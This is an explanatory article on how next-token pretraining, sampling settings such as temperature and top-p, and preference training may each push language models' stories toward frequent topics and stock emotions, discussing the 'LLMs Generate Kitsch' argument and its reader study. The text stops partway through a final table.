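# Next-token pretraining and the pull toward frequent topics and stock emotions in generated text

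## How a language model is trained and how it writes a story

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers first train it only to predict text, using a very large collection of writing, and then adjust it to serve as an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Users often ask these assistants for stories. The stories are fluent, but they are similar to a degree that has puzzled researchers, who disagree about how much of the similarity comes from the first and largest stage of training.

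Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent "Write a story" and four close rewordings, such as "Tell me a story", to four models, 1,000 times each. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. The requests specified no place, characters or plot, yet just over half of the 20,000 stories mentioned a lighthouse and more than a quarter had a character named Elias. The four models were small, which kept the cost down, but Hamilton and Mimno observed the same patterns in larger models of the same families. A slightly more detailed request does not obviously make the stories more varied. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeated requests for a story with one particular title produce stories with similar characters, events and style.

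### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "The keeper climbed the", a model might give 0.4 to "stairs" and 0.3 to "steps", and spread the remaining 0.3 over tens of thousands of other tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

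Next-token prediction means training the model to assign high probability to the token that actually comes next. The training program takes a passage from the collection (the corpus), looks up the probability that the model gave to each true next token, and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that those probabilities rise. The quantity that it pushes down is the loss. For a passage of T tokens x₁, x₂ and so on,

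loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every position t in the passage. In words, the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability of the true next token. A true next token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. (The textbook by Lambert (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leaves out the division by T, which does not matter for the idea.)

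The formula has no term for quality or originality. The correct token at each position is the one that appears in the training text. Because of the logarithm, the loss is also very large when a model rules out something that people do write. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives the example of a dialogue model that puts all its probability on "I don't know". Its loss becomes infinite as soon as the test data contain any other reply.

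### Drawing a story token by token

The model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token. Usually a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a special token that marks the end. The stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected averaged 640 words, so each took several hundred draws. The probabilities at each step depend on the tokens already drawn, such as the name "Elias" in the first sentence.

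Two settings change the probabilities before the draw. The first is temperature. The model computes a raw score u for each token, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with a temperature t:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/t)

At t = 1 these are the probabilities the model learned. A temperature below 1 sharpens them and a temperature above 1 flattens them. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At t = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at t = 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

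The other setting is top-p sampling, in which the program keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from them. With p = 0.8 in the same example, the third token drops out and the other two rise to 0.67 and 0.33. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed the method in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because GPT-2, an OpenAI model of that year, produced incoherent text when they sampled from its unaltered probabilities. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to make a passage incoherent.

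A low temperature and a low p are unlikely to fully explain why generated text is monotonous, although both shift probability from rare tokens to common ones. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta, for a random persona 10,000 times at temperature 1, and more than a tenth of the personas had the first name Astrid. The learned probabilities were themselves lopsided. Changing the temperature did not fix the problem, because quality fell sharply.

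### The stages of training

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge corpus. The resulting base model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer requests. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, an international convention on plant varieties and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through later stages of training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. For a base model, "Write a story" is the beginning of a document, which might plausibly continue with the rest of a school worksheet. Comparing a base model's stories with an assistant's therefore requires a prompt that works for both.

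Post-training includes every step that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example requests and answers. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, except that developers normally exclude the request's tokens from it so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. SFT is therefore still next-token prediction, on a much smaller and more selective body of text.

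Preference training changes the target from predicting the next token to producing answers that people prefer. People, or a scoring model that stands in for them, compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers, then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods limit how far the assistant moves from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The training signal now applies to the answer as a whole and no longer depends directly on how often people wrote such answers.

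The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as math problems and programming exercises, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A story has no correct answer to check, so RLVR probably affects fiction mostly as a side effect.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published the training data and intermediate versions (checkpoints) as well as the final models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents. Post-training follows, with SFT, DPO and RLVR. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter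 model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

Three details of Olmo 3's training make its stages harder to compare cleanly. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base model was trained on more than ordinary human prose. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the project's energy use, the Instruct version had SFT on step-by-step reasoning before SFT on instructions. The reinforcement learning for the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, also covered general chat, so it did not wholly exclude fiction.

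Some other developers use a different order. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through reinforcement learning, then another round of SFT, then more reinforcement learning. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models, then merging their skills into one model. The makers of the leading commercial assistants do not publish their full training methods, so outsiders can only infer what each stage contributed.

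### Form and content

Generated stories can be alike in form (wording, grammar and style) or in content (topic, plot and emotion). Tevet and Berant illustrate the difference with two sets of five replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The first set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" The second includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The wording varies in both sets, but all five replies in the second give the same answer.

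The difference matters for measurement because two lighthouse stories may share hardly a phrase and still be the same story to a reader. When Tevet and Berant compared many sets of both kinds, human judges could tell them apart, but a standard count of distinct word sequences did not separate them. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, a 2025 study, likewise found low agreement between measures of form and measures of content for sentences about everyday situations.

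Tevet and Berant also concluded that temperature and similar settings mostly affect form rather than meaning. Their evidence is indirect. The word-sequence measures closely tracked temperature but were poor at detecting differences in content. They used GPT-2, which is very weak by present standards, so the result is little more than a reason to check the point on newer models.

### The mode, the average and a typical sample

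The common claim that a language model writes the average story is a fair description of how the text reads, but it is misleading as an account of the mechanism because it conflates three different things. *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, a 2024 New Yorker essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, makes a version of this claim. It suggests that a program may "take an average of the choices that other writers have made", and that this explains why its prose is so often bland.

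Training pools probabilities from the stories in the corpus. It doesn't average the stories themselves, because an average requires quantities that can be added and divided, such as story lengths. If half the writers in the corpus set a certain kind of tale at sea and half set it in the desert, a model that has learned this will produce a sea story about half the time and a desert story the other half, rather than a blend of the two.

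The mode is the single most probable output, and it can look very different from most outputs. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Locally Typical Sampling* with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about eleven million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there is only one sequence of 100 heads, and there are more than 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60, so in practice someone who flips the coin 100 times will get roughly 60 heads and never 100. A sequence with roughly 60 heads is a typical sample. Formally, a sequence is typical if its average log-probability per symbol is close to the process's long-run average.

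Text behaves similarly. When Holtzman and colleagues had a program search for a highly probable continuation of a news item about unicorns, instead of sampling one, GPT-2 repeatedly produced the name of a Mexican university. Meister and colleagues mention a translation experiment in which the most probable output was usually an empty string. Neither of these is an average text, and ordinary sampling rarely produces them.

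Most of the lighthouse stories are different texts, so they are not the mode in this sense. But "lighthouse" is the mode of the much coarser distribution over settings. If a model puts half its probability on stories with lighthouses, a program that samples faithfully from it will return a lighthouse half the time. The same is true of plots and emotions. Generated stories can therefore be alike without any search for the most likely text, and the explanation must account for how the model came to put so much probability on a few settings, plots and emotions.

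### The dispute

There is disagreement over which part of this process draws generated stories toward the same topics and feelings. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, attribute it to next-token prediction. They argue that topics that are frequent in the training text become frequent in the output, and that stock emotions, the broad feelings such as love or nostalgia that most readers recognise at once, are bound to be more frequent in that text than any particular mixed emotion. The opposing view is that next-token prediction only copies the frequencies of the corpus, so any narrowing beyond the corpus must come from the sampling settings or later training. Lanchantin and colleagues provide part of the argument for a third position, that preference training causes most of the narrowing by concentrating probability on the answers that score best, which strengthens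 tendencies the base model already had.

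## The argument that frequent emotions in training text become stock emotions in stories

Klinge and colleagues argue that next-token prediction draws stories toward common feelings, as part of a larger claim that language models systematically generate kitsch. The word came into use around 1870 in Munich, where painters and art dealers applied it to cheap artistic goods. It now covers garden gnomes, pulp fiction and sentimental music, and it usually expresses contempt. Klinge and colleagues use it more narrowly, for work that looks like art but aims to appeal to a mass audience rather than to communicate something.

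### Kulka's three criteria for kitsch

Klinge and colleagues take their criteria for kitsch from the philosopher Tomas Kulka's *Kitsch and Art* (1996). The first is that kitsch depicts a subject that reliably sets off a stock emotion. A picture of children running on grass reminds almost anyone of a happy childhood, whether or not the picture is any good. Love, family, friendship, nostalgia, patriotism and religion all work this way. A son's relief, mixed with shame, at the death of a difficult father would move fewer people, or at least fewer at once.

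Kulka's second criterion for kitsch is that people can identify the subject instantly and effortlessly. This takes technical competence, because people aren't moved by a subject they can't make out. The style must also be conventional, because a new one would slow people down. Kitsch therefore borrows styles that other artists invented and the public has already accepted.

The third criterion is that kitsch doesn't substantially enrich what people already associate with its subject. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet reminds its owner of a good week in Paris but adds nothing to the memory. It is worthless to someone with no connection to Paris.

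### From the training objective to the emotion

Klinge and colleagues trace these properties to different parts of how a model works. A program that draws tokens from a list of probabilities has no artistic intention, they argue, so it has no experience of its own to add to a subject. Competent and conventional wording comes from pretraining on a very large amount of human writing. Some sampling settings reinforce the convention. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step and so makes some unusual wordings impossible. For emotions, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

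1. Next-token prediction rewards a model for giving high probability to tokens that are frequent continuations in the training text.
2. This affects content as well as wording, because a model reproduces and recombines the topics of its training text. Topics that were frequent there therefore tend to be frequent in the output.
3. Broad emotions are bound to be more frequent in the training text than any particular complex and nuanced emotion.
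4. The model therefore tends to produce text that evokes stock emotions.

On Kulka's account, the emotional force of kitsch comes from its subject, so the argument requires that people often write about subjects such as lovers parting or a parent dying, but not that they often use emotion words. The model also doesn't have to exaggerate. If most ordinary writing relies on stock emotions and good fiction is the exception, a model that copied ordinary writing faithfully would produce stories noticeably more sentimental than good fiction. A request such as "Write a story" names no emotion, so the emotion in the story depends on the probabilities the model has learned.

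On emotions, the authors write only that training "can give LLMs a tendency" toward stock ones, but they conclude that kitsch "seems to be a necessary consequence" of current training, which is much harder to defend. The step about emotions may be a fairly late addition to the argument. In an online summary of an earlier, single-author version in November 2025, Koller did not mention how frequent different emotions are, and attributed the conventional surface to the training data and the mass appeal to RLHF.

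In their 2026 paper, Klinge and colleagues also give preference training a large role, calling RLHF "an engine for promoting outputs with mass appeal". They cite psychological research on fluency, or how easily people take something in. People tend to like familiar symbols, prototypical objects and clear outlines, and in general they like things more the faster they can process them. If the people who compare a model's answers share this taste (a form of typicality bias), their choices would favour stories with familiar subjects and obvious feelings. Klinge and colleagues also cite a study by Porter and Machery (2024), which found that readers preferred poems by ChatGPT 3.5 to poems by human poets, apparently because the generated poems were more straightforward.

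The paper gives two possible causes of stock emotions in stories, pretraining and preference training, but does not estimate how much each contributes. Pretraining could produce the stock emotions by itself, or it could produce a wide range of feelings from which preference training selects the popular ones.

Gyburg Uhlmann reached a similar conclusion from literary theory in *The Even Sheen of AI* (2025). As Klinge and colleagues summarise it, Uhlmann proposes kitsch as a more precise metaphor for generated text than "hallucination" or "bullshit". The output is homogeneous because it replicates "well-known patterns of action and simple structures" from the training data, and it arouses emotion without requiring intellectual involvement. This version of the argument emphasises familiar plots, so it could hold even if premise 3 were false. Klinge and colleagues object that it does not engage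 deeply with the technical workings of the models. The argument still needs an explanation of why a model would return to the simple patterns in its training data more than to the complicated ones.

### The reader study

Klinge and colleagues tested whether readers notice the kitsch. They chose ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition, making sure that some were kitschier than others. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant, summarise the theme of each story in fewer than 20 words, then used a second prompt to have it write a new story of similar length from the summary alone. This gave them ten pairs of stories on matching themes.

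In one of the winning stories, a man called Tom sits drinking on a park bench. He was once drunk in a children's playground, screaming Bella's name, and he still doesn't know where she is. GPT-4o's summary begins "A parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss" and then mentions negligence and substance abuse. The story it wrote from this summary is about Sam, who sits in the dark with a whiskey bottle in one hand and his dead daughter's stuffed lion in the other. In the last lines, he thinks he might honour her memory by trying to change.

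In a pilot study, 60 people cast 485 votes on which of two stories was kitschier, without being told where the stories came from. The votes split almost evenly, with 50.7% for the model's story. But the participants also wrote their own definitions of "kitsch", and these varied so much that the overall figure meant little. Klinge and colleagues sorted the definitions into four groups, leaving out five people whose answers were unclear.

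The main study had 101 participants, who cast 505 votes. Each chose one of the four definitions and then applied it to five pairs. This time participants judged the model's story kitschier in 59.5% of the votes, again with large differences between the groups.

| What the reader meant by kitsch | People in pilot | Votes for model's story as kitschier, pilot | People in main study | Votes for model's story as kitschier, main study |
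|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged content | 20 | 68.2% | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and understand | 4 | 70.0% | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 19 | 31.0% | 22 | 31.8% |
| Niche or ironic taste | 12 | 38.9% | 27 | 42.2% |

The 85.1% figure is the one relevant to stock emotions, because these readers chose a definition that describes a story as trying to produce familiar feelings, such as being in love or grieving, with conflict that usually leads to a resolution. But only about a third of the participants chose that definition. The overall 59.5% depends heavily on how many participants chose each definition, so a different group could easily have produced a figure below 50%.

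The participants also said which story they enjoyed more, and they chose the model's story 67% of the time. The share ranged from about 60% to 72% across groups. Klinge and colleagues then estimated how this preference varied with which story readers thought was kitschier, allowing for differences between readers and between story pairs. Readers who defined kitsch by its emotional content had an estimated 63.8% chance of preferring the model's story when they thought it was kitschier, and a 50.0% chance when they thought the human story was. For readers who defined kitsch as easy reading, the figures were 80.0% and 52.0%. The pattern was reversed for readers who equated kitsch with bad art, at 28.6% and 90.7%.

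These preferences fit the argument about RLHF better than the one about pretraining. If people like a story somewhat more when its emotions are obvious, a reward model trained on their preferences will probably score obvious emotions highly. The study does not show this directly, because its participants had no part in training GPT-4o and it found only a correlation between kitsch and enjoyment.

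### Other explanations for the result

The study is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o's stories struck many readers as more sentimental than the winning stories, but much weaker evidence about why. GPT-4o had already undergone post-training, so the stories reflect both of the causes that Klinge and colleagues propose. Having a base model write from the same ten summaries would have tested next-token prediction more directly.

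The choice of human stories also matters, because a jury picked them from a competition, and juries presumably mark down stories that rely on easy sentiment. Under premise 2, a model's output should resemble its training text, which contains far more ordinary writing than prizewinning fiction. The same 85.1% could have come from a model that copied the average amateur story perfectly or from one that was much more sentimental than any amateur. To tell these apart, the study would have needed a third set of stories, by unselected human writers.

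The summaries are another problem, since the one that Klinge and colleagues print already contains "heartbreaking", "guilt", "despair" and "tragic". A summary of fewer than 20 words has little room for what made the original distinctive, and the prompt told GPT-4o to leave out any reference to the story's style. The model therefore started from a list of large feelings, whereas the human author started from a bench, a playground and a missing child. A person given only that summary might also have written about a grieving father with a bottle.

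I would not put everything down to the summary, however: 

the summary contains no hint of recovery, and GPT-4o added the hopeful ending. That ending matches the definition that the 85.1% group was applying, in which conflict serves to bring a resolution. The number of stories also limits what follows from the study. The 505 votes concern only ten pairs, all from one model and one pair of prompts, so more readers would not have made the result more general.

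### Common one by one, or common together

Premise 3 says that each broad emotion is more common than "any particular" nuanced one, but this doesn't imply that broad emotions are more common in total. Suppose that love, grief and nostalgia each dominate 10% of the stories in a corpus, and that 350 different mixed emotions each dominate 0.2%. Each broad emotion is then 50 times as common as any mixed one, which satisfies premise 3. Yet mixed emotions account for 70% of the stories, so a model that copied these proportions would usually write about a mixed emotion, and its stories about them would be spread evenly across all 350.

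So the conclusion needs a further premise. One possibility is that broad emotions are more common in the corpus than all the nuanced ones combined. The other is that some process shifts probability toward whatever is already most common. In the example, squaring each emotion's share and rescaling would raise the combined share of the three broad ones from 30% to about 96%. Preference training might cause such a shift, but next-token prediction does not obviously do so, since a model that reproduces the proportions of its training text does not exaggerate them.

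Premise 3 is also ambiguous about what counts as a broad emotion. A story about grief mixed with relief is still a story about grief. If such stories count toward the total for grief, the premise is true by definition, because a part cannot be larger than the whole. It is an empirical claim about how people write only if "grief" means grief with little else mixed in.

### How often people write about broad and mixed emotions

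Most available counts of emotions come from short social media posts. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, had raters label 58,009 Reddit comments with one or more of 27 emotions, or as neutral. Admiration was 30 times as frequent as grief, even after the researchers had reduced the share of the most common emotions to balance the data. Klinge and colleagues would expect such unevenness, but grief, one of their readers' standard examples of a stock emotion, is rare here. *EmoS* (2026), a benchmark for recognising emotions, also reports that grief makes up only 0.1% of MELD, a dataset of dialogue. People seldom express grief in Reddit comments, but characters often die in fiction, so an emotion's frequency in one kind of text is a poor guide to its frequency in another.

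Posts on Vent, an app whose users tag each post with an emotion, look more favourable to the argument. Lykousas, Patsakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sharing emotions at scale*, collected 33.6 million posts with 705 different tags. *LEIA* (Aroyehun, Malik and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most frequent tags cover the vast majority of posts, so the rare tags do not add up to more than the common ones, unlike the mixed emotions in the invented corpus above. But many of the rare tags were temporary tags for seasons and festivals, and each post carries only one tag, so someone who feels both relieved and ashamed has to choose between them.

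The ranking of emotions on Vent also depends on how they are grouped. Takahashi and Tsugawa (2026), in *Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent*, sorted 18.7 million posts by active users into seven categories. Sadness had 27.4% of the posts, happiness 19.5% and affection 9.5%. Aroyehun and colleagues used a narrower set of tags, in which happiness included only "happy" and "excited" while affection included eight tags, from "caring" to "infatuated". Affection made up 15% of their training data and happiness 13%. The two studies also filtered the posts differently, but much of the reversal probably comes from how each team grouped the tags. A category such as sadness can look dominant because it combines many feelings that a novelist would treat separately.

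The evidence on mixed emotions is more direct. In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, Öhman and Mohammad (2026) found that 3.84% of the individual raters' judgments in GoEmotions that named an emotion combined a positive one with a negative one. Combining labels at random, at the same overall frequencies, would have produced 9.31%, so raters put opposite feelings together less often than chance. In a separate set of tweets in English, Arabic and Spanish, 11.8% of those with any emotion label had both positive and negative labels.

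These low figures are some evidence that mixed emotions are rare even when all of them are added together, which would answer the objection to premise 3, but they come from GoEmotions comments of at most 30 tokens and may not hold for stories. The share of judgments with opposite emotions rose from 1.08% in the shortest fifth of comments to 6.04% in the longest. A 500-word story has much more room for mixed emotions, although some of what a rater would mark as mixed in a long text is really one emotion followed by another. The count also misses mixtures of two positive or two negative emotions, such as guilt with sadness.

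The labelling itself probably hides some nuance. Demszky and colleagues told their raters to select only emotions they were reasonably confident about. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), five readers each guessed the emotion behind 2,640 Vent posts. On average, 2.95 of the five chose the most common broad category, but only 1.81 chose the most common specific emotion. Some of this gap is inevitable, since readers had 9 categories but 88 emotions to choose from. Still, a dataset that keeps only the labels readers agree on will tend to lose subtle feelings. When Öhman and Mohammad kept only labels that at least two raters had chosen, 2.68% of the comments with an emotion still combined positive and negative ones.

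Word counts give premise 3 some support, though even less directly. In *Natural emotion vocabularies as windows on distress and well-being*, Vine, Boyd and Pennebaker (2020) studied essays in which 1,567 students wrote down whatever came to mind. The students used about one distinct positive and one distinct negative emotion word per 200 words. In blogs by more than 35,000 people, the rate was slightly under one of each per 300 words. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that the names of some more specific emotions, such as contempt and helplessness, appear less often in large text collections, and that vision language models are worse at recognising those emotions. *Positive words carry less information than negative words* (2011) found that emotional vocabulary was used very unevenly in about a trillion words of web text, with positive words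 more common than negative ones.

People evidently use few emotion words, but a small vocabulary can still describe a complicated feeling. About 6% of the words in the students' essays had an emotional tone, so most of the emotion came from repeated words or from words that do not name a feeling. Context also changes what a word conveys. Öhman and Mohammad had readers judge 50 words first alone and then in sentences, and their judgments of whether a word was positive or negative changed in 56.8% of cases, compared with 19.9% for control words. The researchers had picked words that were likely to shift, so the figure for ordinary vocabulary is presumably lower.

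Because the argument is about stories, the most relevant frequencies would come from fiction, including the amateur fiction in pretraining data. *Detecting Fine-Grained Emotions in Literature* (2023) comes close to providing them. It describes 200,000 sentences from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older books, labeled with 38 emotions, and it separates grief, despair, disappointment and nostalgia where older datasets had only sadness. But the dataset was built to train a classifier, so the sentences were selected to give each emotion a similar number of examples. This removed the differences in frequency that would have tested premise 3.

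## The reply that likelihood training copies frequencies and does not exaggerate them

A broad emotion can be the most common one in a corpus and still account for few of its stories, so the frequency argument holds only if some process shifts probability toward whatever is already common. The reply is that next-token prediction does not do this. A model that gave common emotions more than their share would predict its training text less well, and further training would correct the excess. This mathematical result holds only under certain conditions, so the dispute is largely about how far real models depart from those conditions, and in which direction.

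### Why exaggeration raises the loss

Suppose that 70% of the stories in a corpus are about grief and 30% are about envy, and that a model only has to predict which kind comes next. If it gives grief a probability of 0.7 and envy 0.3, its average loss is 0.61. If it exaggerates and gives grief 0.9, its loss falls slightly on each grief story but rises much more on each envy story, and the average rises to 0.76. No other pair of probabilities gives a lower average loss than 0.7 and 0.3.

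The same holds for whole texts. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) states the general identity, in which p(x) is the share of text x in the data and q(x) is the probability that the model gives it:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The left side is the average loss per text. H(p) is the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable the texts are in themselves, and no model can change it. Training can therefore reduce only the last term, the KL divergence from the data to the model:

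KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x))

This is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every text. Lambert derives the same result for SFT.

A model that gives every text the right probability also gives every topic and emotion the right probability, because the probability of a grief story is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that are grief stories. Sampled at temperature 1 with no tokens cut off, such a model would produce grief stories exactly as often as they appear in the corpus. The corpus here is the mixture the developers trained on, after they filtered some sources and repeated others, and it may differ a good deal from human writing at large.

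### The two directions of KL divergence

No real model is perfect, so it matters which errors the loss penalizes most. KL(p‖q) averages over the data, so it becomes large when the data contain something to which the model assigns almost no probability. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), averages over the model's own output. It becomes large when the model often produces something that is rare in the data, and what the model leaves out has little effect on it.

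A corpus might have two peaks, with nearly all its adventure stories set either at sea or in the desert and 1% a muddle of the two. One imperfect model could write almost only sea stories, while another could spread its probability evenly and so write far too many muddled stories.

| | Sea | Desert | Muddle | KL(data‖model) | KL(model‖data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
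| Model that writes mostly sea stories | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Model that spreads evenly | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Next-token training minimises KL(data‖model), so it favours the model that spreads evenly, even though that model also produces muddled text. Training that minimised KL(model‖data) would favour the model that gives the desert almost no probability. Reinforcement learning, as used in preference training, does minimise a divergence in this reverse direction. So when a model trained on next-token prediction can't fit its data exactly, the loss pushes it to be too broad rather than too narrow.

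### Word frequencies

GPT-2 evidently learned roughly how common each word is, which is the easiest kind of frequency to check. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) averaged GPT-2's predictions over all positions in 5,000 passages of human text and compared the average with the word frequencies in the training corpus. The KL divergence was 0.14 for each of the four sizes of GPT-2. Removing one small set of parameters from the smallest model made rare words more probable and raised the divergence to 0.83. Sampling settings had no influence on these results because the model generated no text. Learning how common each word is, however, is much simpler than learning how common each emotion is.

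Choi, Hong and colleagues (2020) argue in *F²-Softmax* that likelihood training itself biases a model toward common words, because a few words make up so much of any text. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles with the ordinary loss and had it continue passages from a test set. Its continuations used about 8,500 different tokens, compared with roughly 15,000 in human text. But they used top-k sampling for this test, which favours common tokens whatever the model has learned. Their remedy also changed the sampling, by first picking a frequency band and then a token within it, so that rare tokens no longer competed with common ones. The experiment therefore can't separate a bias in training from a bias in sampling.

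Holtzman and colleagues had a different reason to suspect exaggeration. They noted that people avoid stating the obvious, and conjectured that models trained one word at a time are "forced to favor the lowest common denominator". This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics above, because the product of next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over texts, including that of writers who avoid the obvious. Their own measurements are also evidence against the conjecture, since text sampled from GPT-2's unaltered probabilities was less predictable than human text and slightly overused rare words.

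### Imperfect models tend to be too broad

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is difficult to tell whether a model's estimate is wrong. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, therefore made an artificial language whose sentence probabilities they knew. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. Then they trained new models on a million of the generated sentences and compared the probabilities these models gave to 500,000 unseen sentences with the true ones.

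The new models underestimated the probability of most unseen sentences, and the rarer the sentence, the more they underestimated it. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but the improvement levelled off before the error reached zero. This loss of probability for rare sentences only appears to support the frequency argument, because the lost probability went to ill-formed sentences and not to the most common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues scrambled the test sentences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions, scored 15 million of the results, and found that the models gave them too much probability.

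An error of this kind could still favour common sentences indirectly. Suppose common and rare sentences each make up half of a language, and a model assigns 50% of its probability to common sentences, 40% to rare ones and 10% to gibberish. If a sampling setting then removes the gibberish, common sentences make up 56% of the output and rare ones 44%. LeBrun and colleagues didn't test this, and it would not apply straightforwardly to emotions. A rare sentence is an improbable string of words, and so is almost any particular 500-word story about grief. The error would therefore also take probability away from stories about common emotions.

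Those were small models and short sentences. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) provides the best evidence for larger models and longer texts. It compares a model's average loss on human text with its entropy, which is its average loss on text it generated. The two would be equal in a model that had copied its data perfectly. The model's text is too predictable if its entropy is below its loss on human text, and too varied if its entropy is above it.

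Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with roughly half a billion to 70 billion parameters. In the fiction task, each model received a prompt from a Reddit writing forum and the first 128 tokens of a story written for it, then continued the story at temperature 1. The models' entropy was well above their loss, and the gap widened as the text grew longer. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally draws a very rare token, which leaves it very uncertain about what comes next and so more likely to draw another.

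Larger models were hardly better on ordinary text. At the rate of improvement Cao and colleagues estimate, reducing the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. However, they found that instruction-tuned models had lower entropy, and that in the largest ones it had fallen below the loss.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a much smaller test of the same kind. They had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue 20 pieces of web text at temperature 1, and the model's entropy stayed roughly flat throughout. The two studies' results differ on whether the text becomes more erratic as it goes on, but a base model at temperature 1 did not become steadily more predictable in either.

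Entropy is a crude measure here because it combines variety of wording with variety of content. The results make it unlikely that pretraining leaves models too narrow in general, but it could still do so for emotions.

### Temperature and top-p

Developers lower the temperature or cut off unlikely tokens partly to correct these errors. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding every token below a certain probability can guarantee that every remaining token could really have come next. This also discards some good rare tokens.

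Holtzman and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 GPT-2 passages for each method. They reported perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, so a low value means predictable text.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages that ended in a repetitive loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| GPT-2, unaltered probabilities | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| GPT-2, top-p 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
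| GPT-2, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| GPT-2, top 40 tokens at temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| GPT-2, always the likeliest token | 1.50 | 73.66% |

A mild top-p setting reduced the unpredictability of GPT-2's text to about the human level, and stronger settings made the text far more predictable than human writing. So whether sampling narrows the output relative to human writing depends on how strong the setting is, and some apparent narrowing only removes the excess variety of an imperfect model.

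Always taking the most likely token can suppress a specific word in favour of a common one, even when the model gives the specific word a reasonable probability. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a math problem about sharing cookies at a birthday party. After "There are 4 friends", a small Llama model gave "invited" a probability of 16%, and continuing with that word would have led it to count the host as well. A comma was more probable, so the program chose it, and the model divided the cookies among the four friends alone. Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 would have chosen "invited" about one time in six.

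Suppose a program could choose a story's main emotion in a single draw, and a model had learned the proportions in the first column of figures below. A temperature of 0.5 squares each share and rescales the results to sum to 1. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 then keeps only love, grief and nostalgia, which together have about 92% of the probability.

| Main emotion | Learned share | At temperature 0.5 | Then with top-p 0.9 |
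|---|---|---|---|
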